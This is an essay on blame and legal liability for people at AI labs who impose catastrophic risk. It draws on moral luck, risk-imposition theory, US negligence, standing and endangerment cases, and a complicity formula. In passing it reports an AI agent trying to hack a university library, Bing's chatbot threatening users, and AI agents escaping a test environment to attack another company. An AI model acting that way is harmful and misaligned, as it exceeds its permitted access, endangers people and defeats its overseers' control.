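Anyone who judges AI staff sees only one version of events, and so risks guessing what the staff knew from how things turned out. People may now assume that the labs are being careful because there has been no catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the survivors would probably think that the same staff had been obviously negligent.

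Williams was less willing to set results aside. He described a painter, based loosely on Gauguin, who leaves his family to work in Tahiti without knowing whether he has the talent. Only success could justify his leaving. People at AI labs sometimes reason like this when they say that cures for diseases will make the risk worthwhile. But Williams accepted that even a successful painter might have no justification that his family would have to accept, and the people an AI lab endangers are in the same position as the family.

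Williams also described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel worse about it than a bystander would, and perhaps to want to make amends. A careful engineer whose model caused a disaster would probably feel the same, but her distress would not be evidence that she had done wrong.

Nagel's problem also covers luck in a person's circumstances. He compared a Nazi collaborator with a German who would have behaved just as badly but whose employer had moved him to Argentina in 1929. Drake Thomas similarly said that most people would fail in the same way as AI lab staff. If he is right, many of us are lucky that no lab offered us a job. That should make us less smug, but it does not excuse the people who took one, just as the collaborator is not excused because the man in Argentina would have done the same.

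### What is wrong with imposing a risk?

When a danger passes without hurting anyone, it is not obvious whom the risk-taker has wronged. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek tried to explain this in a 2012 article and a 2017 book, *Imposing Risk*. To isolate the wrong, he considers cases in which the danger injures no one and the person exposed to it never finds out, so she isn't frightened either. In *Are Risks Wrong?* (Jotwell, 2013), a review of the article, the law professor Anthony Sebok points out that if risking is wrong in itself, it should not matter whether an injury follows.

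Oberdiek argues that a risk takes away options. If someone sets a trap in a field, you can no longer safely step there, even if you never try to. Similarly, a drunk driver reduces the choices of the pedestrians he happens to miss. Sebok was not persuaded that losing an option you never knew about makes your life worse.

Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, has a better objection. Suppose a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could kill her at any time. She cannot make herself safer by avoiding anything, so the trap describes her situation poorly, yet the surgeon has plainly wronged her. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would resemble the sponge more than the trap. A simpler explanation covers both cases: it is wrong to expose someone to a serious chance of death for reasons she could reasonably refuse to accept.

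Oberdiek is more helpful on which probability to use. His solution is to use the evidence that a reasonable person would have gathered before acting, so an engineer cannot reduce the risk she answers for by choosing not to investigate. If only her own belief counted, she could make her work permissible by being optimistic. Past frequencies don't settle the question either, because the answer depends on which past events one counts. A new AI model looks very safe compared with earlier software, almost none of which killed anyone, but much less safe compared with the arrival of a more intelligent species.

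He adds that people who impose a risk must describe it in its gravest form. A mine owner should consider the danger to miners rather than the lower average danger to everyone who lives in coal country. Simons asks how narrowly the group should be defined, since the danger is higher still for miners who are careless or already ill. A similar question arises for AI. If the gravest form meant the most alarming estimate that any expert had published, almost all AI research would look reckless, and an engineer would have no reason to work out which estimates were sound.

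Oberdiek also proposes that a risk is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject the principle that allows it, given what they themselves stand to gain and lose. This test differs from cost–benefit analysis, in which small gains for many people can outweigh a death. The test may seem too strict, because Amish farmers gain little from cars that could kill them. Oberdiek replies that even they benefit from a general permission to take risks of that size.

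That reply does not help AI labs much, because no everyday activity has even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A patient with a fatal disease might accept that risk for a cure, but the parents of a healthy child could reasonably refuse it on her behalf. If the chance were one in a billion, their refusal would be harder to defend. People therefore cannot use the test to decide whether the labs' work is permissible until they agree at least roughly on the probability.

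### Why does a negligence suit need an injury?

In American law, carelessness that hurts nobody usually doesn't give anyone a claim for negligence. A group of Marlboro smokers tested this rule in New York. They were all over 50 and had smoked the equivalent of at least a pack a day for 20 years, but none had been diagnosed with lung cancer. They wanted Philip Morris to pay for regular chest scans that can find tumours early.

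New York's highest court rejected the claim for scans in *Caronia v Philip Morris USA, Inc*. Writing for the majority, Pigott (2013) held that a threat of future harm is not enough for liability, and that requiring an injury helps judges tell who has a real claim. He feared that without this rule, tens of millions of people exposed to a harmful substance could sue, and might use up money needed by people who were already ill. He accepted that the scans had good public health reasons behind them but thought the legislature was better placed to arrange them.

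Chief Judge Jonathan Lippman wrote in dissent that lung cancer usually causes no symptoms until it has spread, and that by then fewer than one patient in ten survives. The smokers could therefore sue only when the scans were of little use to them. Courts in other states also disagree. Massachusetts allowed a similar claim against Philip Morris in 2009, a year after Oregon refused one.

Lippman's objection is even stronger for AI, because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed most people. But the smokers had better evidence than people who fear AI. Doctors could estimate the smokers' chance of cancer from what had happened to earlier smokers, while there have been no superintelligent machines from which to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Pigott did not defend Philip Morris's conduct in the decision, but he quoted an earlier ruling that not every "deplorable act"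 entitles people to damages.

### Why do federal courts reject speculative injuries?

People who fear a future harm can ask a judge to prevent it instead of asking for damages. In a federal court they must first establish standing by showing that the defendant has injured them or is about to. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) shows how demanding this can be. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They feared that the government would listen to their calls, because they often spoke to the kind of people it might target.

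The justices dismissed the case by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that this one depended on five steps. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law rather than another, get a special court's approval and intercept a conversation, and the plaintiffs would have to be part of that conversation. Some plaintiffs had already spent money on precautions, but Alito wrote that people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money because of a fear.

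Alito was right that a long chain of events is less likely than it looks. If each of five independent steps is 80 percent likely, the chance of all five is about 33 percent. But a one-in-three chance of serious harm is a very good reason to be careful, even if it would not count as "certainly impending". Breyer (2013), writing for the four dissenters, thought the interception was as likely as most future events that people predict by common sense. Alito admitted in a footnote that the court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, but said plaintiffs could not rely on guesses about what independent people would choose to do.

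A claim that a lab's next model will cause a catastrophe depends on a similar chain. The catastrophe happens only if the model is capable of it, the safeguards fail, the model or someone using it acts, and nobody stops it in time. A federal judge would probably find this too speculative. Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits that want to freeze AI development sued in a California state court, where the federal rule on standing does not apply. They also rely on past events, and their complaint begins with incidents such as an AI agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

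The nonprofits' argument that they had to divert resources from other work resembles the one Alito rejected. But California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, under the same unfair competition law. If the nonprofits lose on this point, the judge will have decided only that they were not entitled to bring the case, so the labs could not cite the ruling as proof that their work was safe.

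### When is creating a risk a crime?

Prosecutors can sometimes bring charges before anyone is injured. In Pennsylvania, a person commits a felony if he "recklessly creates a risk of catastrophe". Lawyers call this a conduct crime, because the prosecutor must prove what the defendant did but not that any harm followed. Pennsylvania took the offence from the Model Penal Code, and five other states have a similar one. More than two thirds of states also have a crime of reckless endangerment, which covers putting another person at substantial risk of serious injury.

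Elmo Scatena owned a service station in Pittston, Pennsylvania. For almost a year he and his two sons took money to dump industrial waste, including at least 66,000 gallons of cyanide waste, down a hole that led to an abandoned mine. In July 1979 waste from the mine poured into the Susquehanna River and left an oily film from bank to bank for 35 miles. State officials contained most of it. A jury convicted the three men of risking a catastrophe, and they appealed, arguing that no expert had said exactly how toxic the river had become.

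Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld the convictions four to three. Larsen (1985), in *Commonwealth v. Scatena*, wrote that it did not matter that the officials had averted a disaster. He compared the Scatenas to a driver who speeds through a red light with a bus full of children and luckily hits nothing.

Justice John Flaherty, in dissent, described someone who drops a lit match on the marble floor of a skyscraper. This is stupid, but it does not risk a catastrophe unless something nearby could burn. Flaherty thought the prosecutors should have had to prove that the waste could have caused widespread injury, and he noted that they had not shown it killed a single fish. His principle is sound, even if it fit the Scatenas' case badly. A court can punish a person for creating a risk before any harm occurs, but it needs evidence that the risk was real.

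In the Pennsylvania case *Commonwealth v. Karetny*, engineers had warned that a pier in Philadelphia was in danger of collapsing. Its operators concealed the damage and kept the pier open. In 2000 it fell into the river, killing three women and injuring 43 other people. The state's supreme court held that a jury could convict the operators of risking a catastrophe. It also held that the danger need not come from fire, explosives or anything else named in the statute, as long as it could cause widespread harm.

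Regunberg and colleagues argue that, like the pier's operators, oil companies heard expert warnings, concealed them and kept operating. This theory avoids the main difficulty with the homicide charges that Arkush and Braman propose in *Climate Homicide* (2024), which is that a prosecutor would have to connect a company with particular deaths. The comparison works well for concealment but less well for causation, because no oil company controls the climate the way the operators controlled the whole pier.

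Regunberg works for Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits now suing the AI labs. In October 2024 it helped publish a memo urging New York prosecutors to charge oil companies and their chief executives with reckless endangerment. No prosecutor appears to have tried either idea. In WHYY's *Climate change attorneys say a Pa. statute could be used to prosecute*, Seth Weber, a retired federal prosecutor, predicted that none would, because much of the conduct was decades old, the companies had government permits, and fines of $15,000 to $25,000 per count would not trouble them. Most of these reasons suggest that a prosecution would be difficult or pointless, not that the executives were innocent. The permits are a partial excuse, because officials who license an activity share responsibility for it, but a poor one for a company that misled those officials.

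An AI executive's public warnings would help a prosecutor prove that he was aware of the risk, but the defence could easily find experts to say that the risk was neither substantial nor unjustifiable. A narrower danger would make a stronger case. Suppose evaluators report that a model gives a beginner usable instructions for making a virus, and the manager hides their report and releases the model. That is much closer to the example of the pier, because someone has inspected the model and found the danger.

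Even under these laws, luck affects the punishment. In Pennsylvania, recklessly causing a catastrophe is a more serious felony than recklessly risking one, even if the two defendants behaved identically. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a criminal who is just as dangerous and wicked should get a lighter sentence because the harm happened not to occur. Lawmakers may have practical reasons for the difference, but it does not show how much blame each defendant deserves.

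### Is asking for proof a delaying tactic?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such demands repeat an old tactic. In 1965 a cancer doctor testified to Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action".

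Casper and colleagues object to waiting for evidence, not to evidence itself. They argue that waiting can stop people from getting it, because AI companies control much of it and have reasons not to share it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch.

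Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting requirements quickly, because the reports will reduce the uncertainty. The argument is persuasive, and Newsom seems to have accepted something like it. In 2025 he signed California's transparency act, which consists mostly of reporting rules.

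S. J. Green was a British American Tobacco scientist who had explained why tobacco companies denied that smoking caused disease. He later broke with the company and wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

This works better as an argument for regulation than as an accusation. The cigarette companies demanded proof that they already had. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because there are no past cases to learn from, and they are not hiding any. A person who honestly asks for evidence has not done what the tobacco companies did, even if she uses the same words. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one group, but they point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known appeal for evidence-based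 AI policy had industry ties that it did not disclose.

A sceptic can also reply that weak evidence cannot justify blame, even if it can justify regulation. A city can require smoke alarms in every house without accusing any owner of arson. To blame an engineer for endangering the world, we need reason to think that she knew, or should have known, that her work was seriously dangerous. If the evidence is weak, she may reasonably doubt that it is.

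The sceptic is right that people cannot be blamed for building the model, but they can be blamed for refusing to test it. Someone who notices a faint smell in her kitchen may reasonably think it is probably the drains, but she is still to blame if she lights the cooker without checking for gas. In the same way, weak evidence of danger can be enough to oblige a lab to investigate. A manager who cancels a test because she does not want to know the result is to blame even if the model turns out to be safe.

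When Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, AI agents escaping from a test environment and attacking another company was only a forecast, but in July 2026 it happened. A manager who knows about the break-in has less excuse for skipping the next test, even though the break-in does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

### How much does the probability matter?

The formula in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, (R × B × C) + (R × S), can show how blame might change with the probability of a catastrophe. We can count the catastrophe as 1 and treat badness (B) as the probability that it happens.

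Suppose an engineer helps train a model and a lawyer hides test results showing that it is dangerous. The engineer has only a rough idea of the danger, so her responsibility (R) is 0.5. Her contribution (C) is also 0.5, and her shared purpose (S) is 0. The lawyer has read the results and hides them voluntarily, so his responsibility is 1. His contribution is 0.3, and his shared purpose is 0.2 because he partly shares his employer's wish to keep regulators ignorant. These numbers are illustrative, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

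If the probability is 1 percent, the engineer's grade is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.0025. The lawyer's is (1 × 0.01 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.2), or 0.203. The table also shows their grades at 25 percent, the chance Thomas gives that his own work is a horrible mistake. Its last two rows use a changed formula that also multiplies shared purpose by badness.

| Formula | Person | Probability 1% | Probability 25% |
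|---|---|---|---|
| (R × B × C) + (R × S) | Engineer | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| (R × B × C) + (R × S) | Lawyer | 0.203 | 0.275 |
| (R × B × C) + (R × B × S) | Engineer | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| (R × B × C) + (R × B × S) | Lawyer | 0.005 | 0.125 |

The lawyer is more to blame than the engineer in every case, but the size of the gap depends on the formula. With the original formula, he is about 81 times as much to blame when the probability of harm is 1 percent, and 4.4 times when it is 25 percent. Between those two probabilities, the engineer's grade rises 25-fold, while the lawyer's rises by about a third, because most of his grade comes from his shared purpose, which the probability does not affect. With the changed formula, both grades rise 25-fold and his is always twice hers.

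Under the original formula, the lawyer would score 0.2 even if a catastrophe were impossible, and it is hard to see what wrong he would then be helping with. Under the changed formula, hiding evidence of a very small risk would be only a very small wrong, which seems too lenient for someone who deceives a regulator. The deception could instead be graded as a separate wrong. It has already happened, so its badness does not depend on a forecast.

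The ranking also depends on the numbers we chose. If the engineer had read the test results too, her responsibility would be 1, and the changed formula would give her and the lawyer the same grade.

It may also be wrong to use one probability for both the lawyer and the engineer. By Oberdiek's standard, each person should answer for the risk that the evidence available to them showed. Suppose the hidden results justify an estimate of 25 percent, while everything the engineer could have found out justifies only 1 percent. The changed formula then makes the lawyer 50 times as much to blame as the engineer, partly because he kept her ignorant. That figure may be too high, because her ignorance reduces her blame twice, first by halving her responsibility and then by lowering the probability used for her.
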